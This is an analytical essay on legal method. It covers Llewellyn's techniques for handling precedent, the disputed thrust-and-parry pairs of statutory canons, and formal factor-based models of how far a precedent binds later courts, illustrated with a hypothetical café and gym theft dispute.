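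Becht found an example in *State v Chaney*, which Missouri's supreme court decided in 1961. Chief Justice Hyde wrote what Becht considered a neat area clean-up, but only two other judges joined it. Judge Storckman agreed with Hyde about who should win but thought the case needed a fresh start and proposed a completely different approach. Judges who agree on the result can still disagree about technique, and their choice of technique affects what lawyers can use in later cases.

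The Michigan law professor Luke Cooperrider had doubts about the more ambitious end of this range. He thought lawyers regarded continuous small adjustments as normal because long usage had made them legitimate. He did not think lawyers or the public expected a court to repeatedly adopt solutions clearly beyond existing doctrine because the legislature had failed to act. He found Llewellyn's position on such changes unclear. The list does little to clarify it, because it shows that a technique exists but not how often a court may use it or how strong its reasons must be.

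### What Llewellyn sampled

Llewellyn based these claims on published opinions, most of which he read in the order they appeared. On the day he counted 26 techniques, single opinions repeatedly used three to six.

For the book, Llewellyn went back to the period before the Civil War. He took consecutive pages from the New York reports for 1842 and the Ohio reports for 1844. He chose the pages at random, except that he made sure to include work by the New York judge Esek Cowen. That exception matters because he regarded Cowen's period as a high point of the open, practical style of judging that he hoped to find.

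The Ohio sample had ten cases and only twenty-two pages of opinion. According to Becht, Llewellyn found three or four varieties of following, and expansion or fresh starts "constantly in play". He also thought the judges clearly saw avoidance as an available technique. But they avoided or restricted only statutes, and nobody suggested overruling a case. The sample therefore supports his claims about creative following much better than his claims about avoidance.

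He then summarized cases from New York in 1939 and later, Pennsylvania in 1944 and Ohio in 1953. He concluded that the "little case, the ordinary case" constantly gives judges occasion for creative choice. This mattered to his argument because a sceptic could dismiss *MacPherson* as a famous exception. He later sampled fifteen states, mainly to study what guides judges' choices, and reported that courts in all fifteen used a range of techniques.

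In a random sample from Illinois, however, Llewellyn counted thirty-nine simple citations of earlier cases as authority and only fifteen uses of other techniques. He also checked samples of such citations and found them accurate. He accepted that settled doctrine strongly constrains courts. After the book came out, he told an audience of lawyers in *A lecture on appellate advocacy* that courts were "extraordinarily careful in their handling of authorities".

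Llewellyn nevertheless thought a court could create something new even when it plainly cited a case. A court that seems merely to follow a case can reverse a trend, change the meaning of a word or classify the facts in a new way. He thought these almost unnoticed changes matter more over the long run than the famous cases. A reader counting citations might record *Losee* as simply following *Loop*, although the judges apparently extended it.

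This reply saves his thesis but makes the Illinois figures hard to interpret. If a plain citation can conceal a creative choice, thirty-nine such citations do not show how often courts were constrained and how often they made a hidden choice. To find out, someone would have to read each cited case and check whether the later court had changed it.

### How far to trust the list

Llewellyn devised the categories, decided which opinions belonged in them and judged whether the techniques were sound. Becht, a sympathetic reader, thought Llewellyn's way of studying opinions was the best available but conceded that it was open to attack because it rested on evaluation. Llewellyn also began with expectations about what he would find.

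Becht wrote that lawyers would recognize every item on the list, though few could readily give an example of many of them, and that Llewellyn considered this familiarity his best evidence for it. In the lecture, Llewellyn said that the book had demonstrated "incontrovertibly" that authorities point in many directions, and that no reviewer had been ready to deny it.

If lawyers recognize a technique, that is good evidence that courts use it, but not that courts are entitled to. Lawyers would probably also recognize the technique of silently disregarding precedents, which some judges use. Llewellyn's best answer is that judges use most of the other techniques openly, in signed opinions that lawyers study and cite. If the profession thought it improper to confine a case to its facts, judges would presumably stop saying that they were doing so. This answer is weaker for techniques such as the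 negative twin, because there the court pretends that earlier judges decided something they never considered.

Opinions are also imperfect evidence of how judges decide cases. Llewellyn wrote that an opinion will accurately report the process of deciding "only by happenstance", and that reporting it is not really the purpose of an opinion. Becht interprets him as expecting opinions to state the grounds of a decision but not the blundering by which the judges reached them. If so, a technique used in an opinion may not have affected the result, since the judges may have chosen it after they knew who would win.

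This only slightly weakens the claim that several justifications are available, because opinions are direct evidence of what judges are willing to offer as a justification. It weakens claims about how freely judges choose more seriously. Hardisty also assumed that judges use rules more to justify results than to reach them, but he thought that deduction from rules had a major influence on results in routine cases. The plain citations in Illinois may reflect that influence, but the opinions would look much the same if judges had reached their results first and then looked up a convenient authority.

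The number sixty-four can also be misleading, because techniques with separate labels don't always give judges additional freedom. If the gym dispute reached the state's highest court, for example, the judges could use the following six techniques, among others.

| Technique | What the judges might write | Does the gym owe care for the phone? | Would Marsh still win on her old facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
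| Follow because the reason applies | Gym members also leave belongings at the invitation of a business. | Yes | Yes |
| Follow while expressing doubt | We might have decided the café case differently, but we apply it. | Yes | Yes |
| Confine to exact facts | The café case concerned a coat on an open hook that staff could see. | No | Yes |
| Decide on the case's own facts | A locked locker raises its own difficulties. | No | Probably |
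| Call it a misapplication | Businesses answer only for belongings that their staff take charge of, and the café court misapplied that principle. | No | No |
| Overrule | The café case is no longer law. | No | No |

Six techniques produce only two answers for the gym and roughly three combinations of answers for the gym and Marsh. Sixty-four techniques therefore do not imply close to sixty-four possible outcomes. Most appeals end with one side winning, so different techniques often lead to the same outcome.

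But the table also shows that Llewellyn had reason to separate the techniques, because they can affect later disputes differently even when the same party wins. The gym wins whether the court confines Marsh's case or overrules it, but café customers keep their protection only if the court confines it. Following the case with doubts leaves the rule in place but encourages the next defendant to attack it.

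Llewellyn does not seem to have cared much about the exact number. In the lecture he said that authorities run in seven directions, offered to make it forty-eight if anyone needed that many, and added that seven was enough to make his point. Two would be enough to show that precedent does not always determine the result, but the longer list is more useful to an advocate, who needs to know what she can ask a court to write.

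A more systematic study could measure how often courts use each technique and whether independent readers agree on which one an opinion uses. Nobody appears to have published a study that codes opinions by Llewellyn's sixty-four techniques, either by hand or by machine. Commercial citation services such as Shepard's label later decisions as following, distinguishing or overruling earlier ones, but their labels are much coarser than Llewellyn's.

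Becht doubted that statistics could show that courts generally reason as Llewellyn described. He wrote that fine categories would make the figures nearly meaningless, while broad ones would hide crucial differences. The first problem is obvious with sixty-four categories and a sample of ten cases. But Becht's objection is about how to count techniques, and a simpler check on Llewellyn's judgment is still possible. Two lawyers could separately label every use of precedent in the same hundred opinions as following, avoidance or a fresh start, and then compare their answers. If they often disagreed, Llewellyn's finer distinctions would deserve much less confidence.

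## Do the canons of statutory interpretation cancel out?

Llewellyn made a similar claim about statutes and left evidence for it that is easier to check. His 1950 article ends with a table of 28 conventional maxims for reading statutes, each paired with one that seems to contradict it. He cited at least one court decision for every entry, and a later scholar reviewed many of those decisions to see whether they supported him.

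### What canons are for

A court can narrow an old case by calling part of the opinion dictum. It cannot do that to a statute, because the legislature enacted every word. Llewellyn still thought judges had comparable leeway with statutes. A legislature puts its policy into fixed words and looks at only one piece of the law at a time. Judges have to fit those words into the rest of the law and make sense of the whole.

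Llewellyn considered it fairly realistic to ask what the drafters of a statute intended when a dispute was of a kind they had in mind, and he thought committee reports and debates could help. But as a statute ages, courts have to apply it to things nobody foresaw. He thought that "dangerous weapon" in a statute of 1840 could include tear gas or an atomic bomb, and that "vehicle" could include a hydroplane with no wheels. In such cases he wanted judges to ask what meaning the words could bear in the new situation, because the legislators had no intentions about it.

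Canons of construction are maxims for interpreting statutes. According to the US Congressional Research Service's guide *Statutory Interpretation*, all approaches start with a statute's language and structure, and judges developed the canons to help when the meaning remains uncertain. Some canons describe how people normally use language. Others, called substantive canons, favour a policy. Under the rule of lenity, for example, a court reads an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

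### Thrust and parry

Llewellyn took the headings of his two columns, "Thrust" and "But Parry", from fencing. He credited the table "in good part" to Charles Driscoll. He complained that lawyers still had to argue as if a statute could have only one correct meaning, and that this produced "two opposing canons on almost every point". Six of the pairs give a fair idea of the table.

| Pair | Thrust | Parry |
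|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A statute cannot go beyond its text." | A court may go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose. |
| 12 | "If language is plain and unambiguous it must be given effect." | Not if a literal reading would have "absurd or mischievous consequences" or defeat an obvious purpose. |
| 13 | If courts had already interpreted a word before the legislature used it, the word keeps that meaning. | Not if the statute clearly requires a different one. |
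| 16 | "Every word and clause must be given effect." | A court may ignore words that got in by mistake or that contradict the rest of the statute. |
| 20 | "Expression of one thing excludes another." | The things mentioned may only be examples. |
| 22 | General words after a list cover only things "of the same general kind or class". | "General words must operate on something", and the canon must not make a statute narrower than intended. |

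Pair 12 matters most in practice. Suppose a statute fines anyone who leaves a bag unattended in a railway station, and a passenger drops hers to pull a child off the tracks. She must pay the fine under the thrust but not under the parry.

Pair 16 concerns words that seem to have no effect. If a statute mentions "coats and outerwear", a court should try to find some outerwear that is not a coat before deciding that the second word adds nothing. But drafters make mistakes. If an amendment leaves in a reference to an office that the legislature has abolished, a court can ignore the reference.

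Lawyers often call the thrust of pair 20 by its Latin name, *expressio unius*. A museum sign offering free entry to children under five implies that a ten-year-old pays. But an advertisement for "sandwiches, soup and cake" doesn't imply that the café refuses to serve tea. The reader must judge from context whether a list is complete.

The thrust of pair 22 is *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". If a statute regulates "cats, dogs and other animals", a court applying this canon would probably read it to cover rabbits but not tigers.

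### A statute about stolen belongings

Suppose the legislature in Marsh's state decides that café customers need more protection than the courts have given them, and enacts this sentence: "The owner of a café, restaurant, bar or other business must pay for belongings stolen from any place where the business invites customers to leave them." A thief then breaks into another gym locker. The new victim no longer has to prove that the gym was careless, only that it is an "other business".

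The gym's lawyer relies on *ejusdem generis*. Cafés, restaurants and bars all serve food and drink, so "other business" means a business of that kind, such as a tea room. On this reading the gym owes nothing.

The member's lawyer uses the parry, arguing that the canon is only an aid to finding the meaning and that the court should not use it to narrow the statute beyond what the legislature intended. She produces a committee report in which legislators complained about thefts from shops and swimming pools. On this reading the gym pays. The other half of the parry, that general words must operate on something, does not help her, because "other business" would still cover tea rooms.

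Both lawyers can cite other canons. The gym's lawyer can argue that a court must give every word effect, and that the words "cafés", "restaurants" and "bars" would be redundant if the statute covered every business. The member's lawyer can answer that the plain meaning of "business" includes a gym.

The first canon, *ejusdem generis*, is also uncertain on its own, because a judge has to decide what the listed things have in common. Cafés, restaurants and bars all serve food. They are also places where people put down their belongings and turn their attention to something else, and so is a gym. The member's lawyer could therefore accept the canon and still win by describing the class in the second way.

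### What Llewellyn inferred

Llewellyn concluded that a lawyer has to "sell" her reading of a statute by means other than the canon, namely the good sense of the situation and a simple, tenable reading of the available words. By good sense he meant roughly what rule would work well for disputes of that type. The member's lawyer would therefore do better to explain why a gym is better able than its members to prevent locker thefts, and then show that "business" can easily include a gym.

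The requirement that a reading be tenable limits what courts can do with the canons. No canon would let a court make a private householder pay for a guest's stolen coat under this statute, since nobody would call a dinner party a business. Llewellyn also thought every lawyer had to know all the canons, which he called "still needed tools of argument."

Many readers saw a more destructive argument in the table. The law professor John Manning, whom Michael Sinclair quotes, wrote that Llewellyn had largely persuaded two generations of academics not to take the canons seriously. *Late-Stage Textualism* (Doerfler 2022) describes their view that judges used the canons mostly as a pretext, and that citing one hid a choice between outcomes the law permitted.

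### Are they really opposites?

Sinclair, a professor at New York Law School, checked the pairs one at a time in three articles. The first, *Only a Sith Thinks Like That* (Sinclair, 2006), covered pairs 1 to 7, and the second covered pairs 8 to 12. The third, also titled *Only a Sith Thinks Like That* (Sinclair, 2008), covered pairs 13 to 16 and summarized the earlier results. For each entry, he read the decision and the legal reference works that Llewellyn had cited. He used only materials available in 1950 to avoid hindsight.

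Sinclair's objection is clearest for pair 13. Llewellyn apparently took both halves from a single sentence in a 1911 handbook by Henry Campbell Black. Black wrote that words keep the meaning courts have already given them "unless the statute clearly requires them to bear a different meaning". Llewellyn printed the part before "unless" as the thrust and the rest as the parry, which, as Sinclair points out, creates only a superficial conflict.

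The decision that Llewellyn cited for the parry did not support it either. Sinclair found a better one, *Plummer v United States* (1912), about a naval surgeon whose pay rose by ten per cent for every five years of service. In an earlier case, the courts had calculated each increase on a salary that already included the previous increases. Congress then directed officials to calculate each increase on the basic yearly pay for the officer's grade. Congress had clearly rejected the earlier interpretation, so judges did not have to choose between two opposed canons to see that it no longer applied.

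Llewellyn made other pairs look more opposed by leaving out qualifications. Two of his sources, Black and Sutherland, wrote that courts should give effect to every word "if possible". Llewellyn dropped those two words from the thrust of pair 16, so the parry seems to contradict it. In pair 14, the thrust is that judicial interpretations of a statute control later cases, and the parry is that the practice of executive officials is strong evidence of the statute's meaning. Black limited the parry to doubtful statutes and long-accepted practices, and added that such practices do not bind courts.

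Sinclair also denied that some entries were canons at all. He defined a canon as a saying with fairly stable wording that courts have used often enough to give it some authority of its own. He thought this excluded all of pairs 8 to 11, which concern a statute's statement of purpose, definitions, instructions to interpreters, and titles. The only exception he found to his general verdict on the first seven pairs was pair 5, on following the state that first enacted a statute. He thought its thrust was ambiguous and contrived to create an opposition.

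A canon can also settle a dispute, as the canon that words have their ordinary meaning did in one of Sinclair's examples. In *United States v Breed* (1832), importers and the government disagreed about whether crushed sugar was "loaf-sugar", which carried a duty of twelve cents a pound. Justice Joseph Story asked what people in the trade meant by the word. The witnesses agreed that loaf-sugar was sugar in loaves, so crushed sugar didn't qualify. The canon would have been much less useful if they had disagreed.

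Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice, had already replied to Llewellyn more briefly in his book *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997). Scalia was the best-known advocate of textualism, the view that judges should follow the meaning a reasonable reader would find in the enacted words, whatever individual legislators had hoped to achieve. He argued that most of the 28 pairs contain two opposite canons only if every foolish remark by a wilful judge counts as a canon. His main example was pair 1, where he accepted that a statute cannot go beyond its text but denied that lawyers generally accept the parry. He thought a canon was one indication of meaning among several, and was not a fraud just because stronger indications could outweigh it.

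Scalia was right that a defeasible rule can still be useful, but his way of removing bad canons from the list is less convincing. Llewellyn cited a 1918 federal decision and a legal encyclopedia for the parry in pair 1. A critic who wants to exclude that parry needs a test for which judicial statements count. If the test is whether the judge went beyond the text, the critic has assumed the answer.

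The two critics also disagree about what can override a canon. Sinclair would let a judge consult a statute's legislative history when its language is inadequate, but Scalia rejected legislative history as a guide to meaning. In the gym case, Sinclair might conclude from the committee report about shops and swimming pools that "other business" includes gyms, while Scalia would have refused to consider the report. They could therefore reach different results even though they agree that *ejusdem generis* and its parry are compatible.

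### Sorting the pairs

The 28 pairs fall into roughly three groups. In some, the parry names an exception to the thrust or a different situation with its own rule. In others, the thrust is a presumption about what words mean, and the parry describes the evidence that would rebut it. In a few, both maxims cover the same dispute and neither overrides the other. The sorting below is this report's own, not Llewellyn's or Sinclair's, and is based only on the wording in Llewellyn's table. Someone who studied the cited cases might move several pairs.

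| Relation | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Real conflict (6) | 1 going beyond the text; 2 statutes that change the common law; 7 retroactive effect; 8 looking behind a stated purpose; 19 unwritten exceptions; 28 strict reading of provisos |
| Rule and exception, or rules for different situations (11) | 3 the common law as background; 5 following the state that enacted a statute first; 6 reading related statutes together; 9 statutory definitions; 10 instructions to interpret liberally; 11 titles and headings; 12 plain language; 14 interpretations by courts and officials; 16 surplus words; 18 grammar; 24 punctuation |
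| Presumption and rebuttal (11) | 4 interpretations that come with a borrowed statute; 13 words that courts have already interpreted; 15 ordinary and technical meanings; 17 repeated words; 20 incomplete lists; 21 general terms; 22 general words after a list; 23 qualifying phrases; 25 "and" and "or"; 26 permission and command; 27 the reach of provisos |

On this count, 22 of the 28 pairs are not contradictions, so "almost every point" was a considerable exaggeration. Sinclair thinks the clashes in pairs 1, 2 and 7 also disappear once a lawyer knows the reasons behind the maxims.

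Pair 2 is a difficult case for him. Under the thrust, courts do not extend statutes that depart from the common law, but under the parry, they interpret such a statute liberally if it is remedial, meaning it provides a remedy for a wrong. The invented statute about stolen belongings fits both descriptions. It departs from the common law by dropping the need to prove carelessness, and it gives theft victims a remedy. Many statutes that create a new right to sue also fit both. A judge might resolve the conflict by studying what problem the legislature was trying to solve, but then the two maxims contribute little to her answer.

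The pairs that do not conflict leave room for judgment too. More than half of the parries depend on purpose, intention, evident sense or justice. For example, a court follows grammar unless that would defeat the purpose, and it attaches a qualifying phrase to the nearest word unless the evident sense requires otherwise. To apply these canons properly, a judge has to form a view of the statute's purpose before she knows whether the rule or the exception applies.

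Llewellyn's inference therefore holds up better than his table. Sinclair comes close to conceding it when he writes that a lawyer needs to understand a statute's context and purpose to use most canons rationally, and that canons cannot replace the usual evidence of that context and purpose. The two men mainly disagree about what that evidence should show. Sinclair looks for the legislature's intention and also wants people to have fair notice of what the law requires, while Llewellyn looks for the good sense of the situation. The difference may be small for a new statute, since Llewellyn expected courts to accept the legislature's policy. It is larger for an old statute, where he thought the search for historical intent was often irrelevant.

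### What opposing justices do with the same tools

Scalia later compiled his own list of canons in *Reading Law*, a book he wrote with Bryan Garner, a writer on legal language. *The Canon Wars* (Krishnakumar and Nourse, 2018), a review essay, reports that Scalia and Garner list 57 canons they consider valid and claim that these make the law more certain and predictable. If so, judges who disagree about a case should rarely be able to cite the same canon for opposite results.

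In *Dueling Canons*, Krishnakumar (2016) examined Roberts Court cases in which the majority and the dissent used the same interpretive tool to support opposing outcomes, which she called "dueling". The Roberts Court is the US Supreme Court since John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. The tools included canons, dictionaries, legislative history, precedent and arguments about practical consequences.

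She found that the justices dueled extensively over the meaning of the text. They dueled much less over legislative history, purpose and intent, although textualists had long criticized those tools as easy to manipulate. The rates of dueling over dictionaries, canons about language, and the rule that judges should read a statute as a whole were virtually identical to those for purpose and legislative history. An abstract of her draft, which appeared as beSpacific's *Dueling Canons*, described all of these rates as low.

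*Yates v United States* (2015) is an example of such a duel. An officer found undersized fish on John Yates's boat and told him to keep them as evidence, but Yates had a crew member throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a federal statute against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Yates won by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, used *ejusdem generis* to limit "tangible object" to things that people use to record or preserve information. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought a fish was obviously a tangible object and denied that the canon supported Ginsburg's narrower reading. She argued that records and documents also *provide* information, so they share the ability to serve as evidence, which a fish has too.

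Ginsburg and Kagan accepted the same canon but disagreed about how to describe the class. Llewellyn's table doesn't cover this kind of disagreement, because he set each canon against a different maxim. A count of duels over the same tool could also miss the kind of disagreement he listed. If the majority relies on plain language and the dissent on absurd results, their disagreement matches his pair 12, but they may not be using the same tool.

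The low rates of dueling over language canons are therefore modest evidence against Llewellyn. They suggest that one side often cites a canon without the other side using it to support the opposite reading. The other side may have had no good answer, or may have thought the canon too unimportant to answer. Krishnakumar also found that the canons did not seem able to make justices vote against their ideology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an unanswered canon usually decides the case.

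Her later counts are less directly useful because they measure how often justices use a tool, not whether their opponents use it too. Critics had accused judges of using substantive canons, such as the rule of lenity, to give a statute whatever meaning they wanted. *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (Krishnakumar, 2017) examined 296 Roberts Court cases and found that much of this criticism was wrong or overstated, and that textualist justices rarely invoked such canons.

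That finding may be out of date. In a commentary on the Supreme Court's tariffs case, SCOTUSblog reports that several justices no longer wait to find a statute ambiguous before using their favourite canons. One of these is the major questions rule, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Judges used to apply such canons last, to break a tie. A judge who starts with one can shape the whole interpretation, so the order in which judges apply the canons is a further choice, which Llewellyn's table does not show.

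Doerfler regards canons as generalizations with exceptions, and he thinks the Court has lately applied them in a "wooden" way. Judges who always used Llewellyn's thrusts and ignored his parries would be more predictable, but they would misread statutes whose drafters meant something unusual.

The largest of these studies, Krishnakumar's *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation* (2026), covers 667 statutory cases and distinguishes seven kinds of argument about the practical consequences of a reading. Textualists have long criticized such arguments, but she finds that textualist judges have long used them to justify their own interpretations. This is close to what Llewellyn would have predicted, because judges who could settle a case with text and canons alone would have less reason to add that the other reading would work badly. But opinions are as imperfect a guide to judges' motives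 here as they were in his own samples. On the textual side, *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) argues more bluntly that the objective evidence the justices claim to apply does not constrain their results.

The 2016 study also supports Llewellyn's original claim about cases. Krishnakumar found that when the justices disagreed about a statute, they were more likely to draw opposite conclusions from precedent or practical consequences than from most traditional canons, such as *ejusdem generis*.

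## Which outcomes does a precedent still exclude?

Judges can disagree so much about precedents partly because the holding of a case, unlike a statute, has no official wording that every court must start from. Judges rarely identify the holding of their own decision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and even when they do, their exact wording does not bind later courts. Those courts have to word the holding themselves, and they can nearly always make it broader or narrower. If nothing limited that choice, a precedent would not exclude any outcome.

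### A thousand rules from one coat

In *A Return to Stare Decisis* (1928), the American law professor Herman Oliphant described the problem of deciding how broad a rule to draw from a case. In his example, a father persuades his daughter to break her promise to marry a man, and the man sues the father and loses. The case could mean that fathers may persuade their daughters to break off engagements, that parents may do so with sons as well, or that anyone may do so with anyone. The broadest rule would be that anybody may persuade anybody to break any promise. The court's decision fits all of these rules, so a lawyer can't choose between them from the result alone. Oliphant wanted lawyers to study what judges did when faced with particular facts, and to pay less attention to what they wrote.

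Arthur Goodhart, an American who taught law in England, thought this was a mistake, because only the opinion reveals which facts the judge considered important. In *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930), he told lawyers to list the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. The holding is that the same result follows whenever those facts recur. Goodhart did not look for it in the judge's reasons or statement of the rule. "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law," he wrote. Priestley (2018) sets out to refute this claim in a work also titled *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case*. Goodhart also presumed that details of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial unless the judge indicates otherwise, which rules out the colour of Marsh's coat and the day she lost it.

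Deciding which facts are material does not settle how to describe them. Julius Stone, a legal philosopher in Australia, made this objection in *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi* (1959), using *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case of the snail in the ginger beer. The dead snail that made Mrs Donoghue ill could also be described as a harmful foreign body or, more generally, a harmful element. The opaque bottle of ginger beer it came in could be described as a container of something for human consumption or as a movable object. Mrs Donoghue herself could be described as a Scottish widow, a woman, an adult or a human being.

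The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in a case about a trustee, a person who holds property for someone else's benefit. The trustee wrongly gives the property away, and a court orders the recipient to return it because she paid nothing. Without the court's reasoning, the material fact could be that she paid nothing, or that she paid less than a reasonable price, less than the beneficiary would have accepted, or less than the trustee could have got on the open market. The outcome alone therefore doesn't settle whether a token payment would have let her keep the property.

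The possible readings multiply quickly if, for example, the lawyers agree that five facts in Marsh's case were material and can describe each one in four ways.

| Fact | Narrowest | Broader | Broader still | Broadest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was taken | A coat | Clothing | A personal belonging | Any movable property |
| Where it was | An open hook that staff can see | Any open hook or shelf for customers | Any place where a business invites customers to leave things | Anywhere on the premises |
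| Who is sued | A café owner | A business that serves food or drink | Any business open to the public | Anyone in charge of premises |
| Who sues | A customer eating a meal | Any paying customer | Any invited visitor | Anyone lawfully there |
| How it was lost | Theft without force | Any theft | Theft or damage | Any loss |

A candidate rule takes one of four descriptions from each of the five rows, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible rules. If a lawyer may also leave out any fact, each row has a fifth option and the total rises to 5⁵ = 3,125. Not all of these are serious proposals, since the rule that leaves out all five facts would let every plaintiff win every case.

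A court only needs to know whether a rule reaches the facts in front of it, so most of the differences between these rules do not matter in any one dispute. If a thief takes another coat from a hook in another café, all 1,024 rules apply. If he takes a scarf, the rules limited to coats no longer apply, which leaves 768. A rule covers the phone in the gym locker only if it uses one of the two broadest descriptions in each of the first three rows and one of the three broadest in each of the others. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 rules. The other 952 do not reach lockers, and they leave the gym's liability open. The judge in the gym dispute only has to decide which of these two groups the rule in Marsh's case belongs to.

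These proportions are not odds, because a lawyer could change them by splitting "clothing" into ten kinds of garment, and because the sentence the judges wrote, about businesses that invite customers to leave belongings, counts as only one of the 72. The judges' reasoning may also favour one level of generality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If they explained that customers cannot watch their coats while they eat, the explanation applies equally to people who cannot watch their phones while they exercise. But some opinions leave the level unclear, or give examples of a category without defining it.

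*An Advocate's Toolbox* concludes, more harshly, that looking only at a case's facts and result provides little or no constraint, since a lawyer can restate the rule almost endlessly. That would follow if a court could devise a new rule for every dispute. But all 1,024 candidate rules support the claim over a second coat on a second café hook, so a lawyer free to pick any of them still cannot use Marsh's case to deny it. Counting outcomes is therefore a better way to measure how much a precedent excludes than counting rules.

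### What a decision ranks

Researchers who build computer models of legal reasoning often describe a case as a set of factors, which are legally relevant patterns of facts that each favour one side. The American philosopher John Horty used factors to give two precise definitions of when an earlier decision binds a later court.

Marsh's case can be described with three factors:

- *p1*, for the plaintiff: the business invited customers to leave their things.
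- *p2*, for the plaintiff: staff could see the place where they left them.
- *d1*, for the defendant: the business charged nothing for this (a detail added here to give the café owner an argument).

The judges ruled for Marsh, so the two plaintiff factors together outweighed the one defendant factor. In a later case, the thief might also have had to break a lock, which is another defendant factor (*d2*).

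Horty's result model ignores the opinion and uses only the factors and who won. It binds a court only if the new case is at least as strong for the earlier winner as the old one was. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) states the condition in the language of sets. Let *W* be the factors that favour the side that won the earlier case, and *L* those that favour the side that lost it. The precedent governs the new case if

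*W*(old) ⊆ *W*(new) and *L*(new) ⊆ *L*(old).

The new case must contain everything that helped the earlier winner and nothing new that helps the other side. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument, meaning that the same result follows with even greater reason.

The factors *p1*, *p2*, *d1* and *d2* can form nine cases in which each side has at least one factor. The plaintiff can have *p1*, *p2* or both, and the defendant can have *d1*, *d2* or both. Under the result model, Marsh's case settles only {*p1*, *p2*, *d1*}, the combination the judges faced. A case missing either *p1* or *p2* is weaker for the plaintiff, and a case with *d2* gives the defendant an argument that the café owner did not have.

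The reason model also takes account of why the court ruled as it did. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines the reason as those of the winner's factors that the judge considered sufficient for the result, despite everything on the other side. Suppose the judges ruled for Marsh because the café had invited her to leave her coat. They thereby ranked the invitation (*p1*) above the lack of a charge (*d1*). Later courts must not reverse that ranking, so they cannot rule against an invited customer when the only factor in the business's favour is that it charged nothing. The reason model therefore settles {*p1*, *d1*} as well, even though the staff in that case could not see anything, which brings the total to two cases out of nine.

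If the judges gave *p1* and *p2* together as their reason, they ranked only the combination above *d1*. They did not decide whether an invitation would have been enough without the view, so {*p1*, *d1*} is open again and the count drops back to one. The result model is the special case of the reason model in which the reason contains all of the winner's factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that the two models can differ because all of a side's factors together make up its strongest reason, but a smaller set may still be strong enough to win.

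### Llewellyn's choice comes back

Horty's definitions start from the earlier court's reason, which a reader has to extract from the opinion. A lawyer who takes the loose view of Marsh's case accepts the judges' broad sentence about businesses and invitations, and so takes the reason to be *p1* alone. On the strict view, the judges only had to decide about a coat that the staff could see, so the reason is *p1* and *p2* together. The model determines what follows from each reading, but not which reading to choose.

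A third lawyer might argue that the café was liable because its staff could see the coat and did nothing, which makes *p2* alone the reason and settles {*p2*, *d1*}. If all three readings are respectable, one of the nine cases is settled on every reading, two are settled only on some, and six are open on every reading. Those six are open because they all contain *d2*, the broken lock. The judges in Marsh's case never compared a broken lock with anything, so no reading of their opinion can show how they ranked it.

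In this example, most of the later court's freedom comes from new facts, and only a little from ambiguity in the old opinion. The balance would change with different numbers. If lawyers recognized a third possible factor for defendants, there would be twenty-one combinations, and Marsh's case would still settle only one or two of them. Some combinations are also more common than others. If most thefts from customers happened at open hooks in cafés, a precedent that settled a single combination could settle most real disputes.

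A precedent can restrict a court's reasons even when it does not restrict the result. In the gym dispute, the gym invited members to use the lockers (*p1*) and charged nothing extra for them (*d1*), and the thief broke a lock (*d2*). Even on the loosest reading, the reason model lets either side win. The judges may rule for the gym because of the lock, but not merely because the lockers were free, since the café owner had the same argument and lost.

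Once the judges decide the gym dispute, the next court has less freedom. This example assumes that everyone accepts *p1* as the reason in Marsh's case. If the gym wins because of the lock, the two decisions together settle four of the nine combinations, two for plaintiffs and two for defendants. If the member wins because of the invitation, they settle six, because the courts have ranked an invitation above both defendant factors. The judges in the gym case were free to choose between these rankings, but a later court that follows precedent has to accept their choice. Horty pictures the common law growing as courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons.

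### Can anything except a rule bind a court?

The American legal theorist Larry Alexander would regard much of this constraint as illusory. In *Constrained by Precedent* (1989), he defended the rule model, in which an earlier court lays down a rule that later courts must apply to every case it covers, unless they have the power to overrule the earlier decision and do so. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a model of this kind, in which a precedent binds whenever its underlying reason applies to the new case, whatever else the case contains.

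Two arguments support Alexander's position. First, if a judge may rewrite a rule whenever she has a good reason, she seems to end up deciding exactly as she would have without it. Second, a judge who thinks an earlier decision was wrong has trouble using it as a standard of comparison. Suppose she believes Marsh should have lost because customers ought to look after their own coats. To decide whether the gym member's claim is "at least as strong" as Marsh's, she would have to compare it with a claim she thinks had no merit.

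The table applies the three models to the nine cases. "Plaintiff" means Marsh's case requires a ruling for the plaintiff, and "open" means it permits either result.

| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model, reason *p1* | Rule model, rule based on *p1* | Rule model, rule based on *p1* and *p2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p1*, *d1* | Open | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Open |
| *p2*, *d1* | Open | Open | Open | Open |
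| *p1*, *p2*, *d1* | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| *p1*, *d2* | Open | Open | Plaintiff | Open |
| *p2*, *d2* | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| *p1*, *p2*, *d2* | Open | Open | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| *p1*, *d1*, *d2* | Open | Open | Plaintiff | Open |
| *p2*, *d1*, *d2* | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| *p1*, *p2*, *d1*, *d2* | Open | Open | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Cases settled | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

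Alexander is right that rules can bind more tightly. A rule based on the invitation settles six of the nine cases, including the gym dispute, because a broken lock is irrelevant under that rule. People who want to know in advance whether they will be liable have good reason to prefer such a rule. But the rule model also makes interpretation matter more. Choosing between the loose and strict readings of Marsh's case changes one outcome under the reason model and three under the rule model, so a court that may not make exceptions has more reason to dispute what the rule was.

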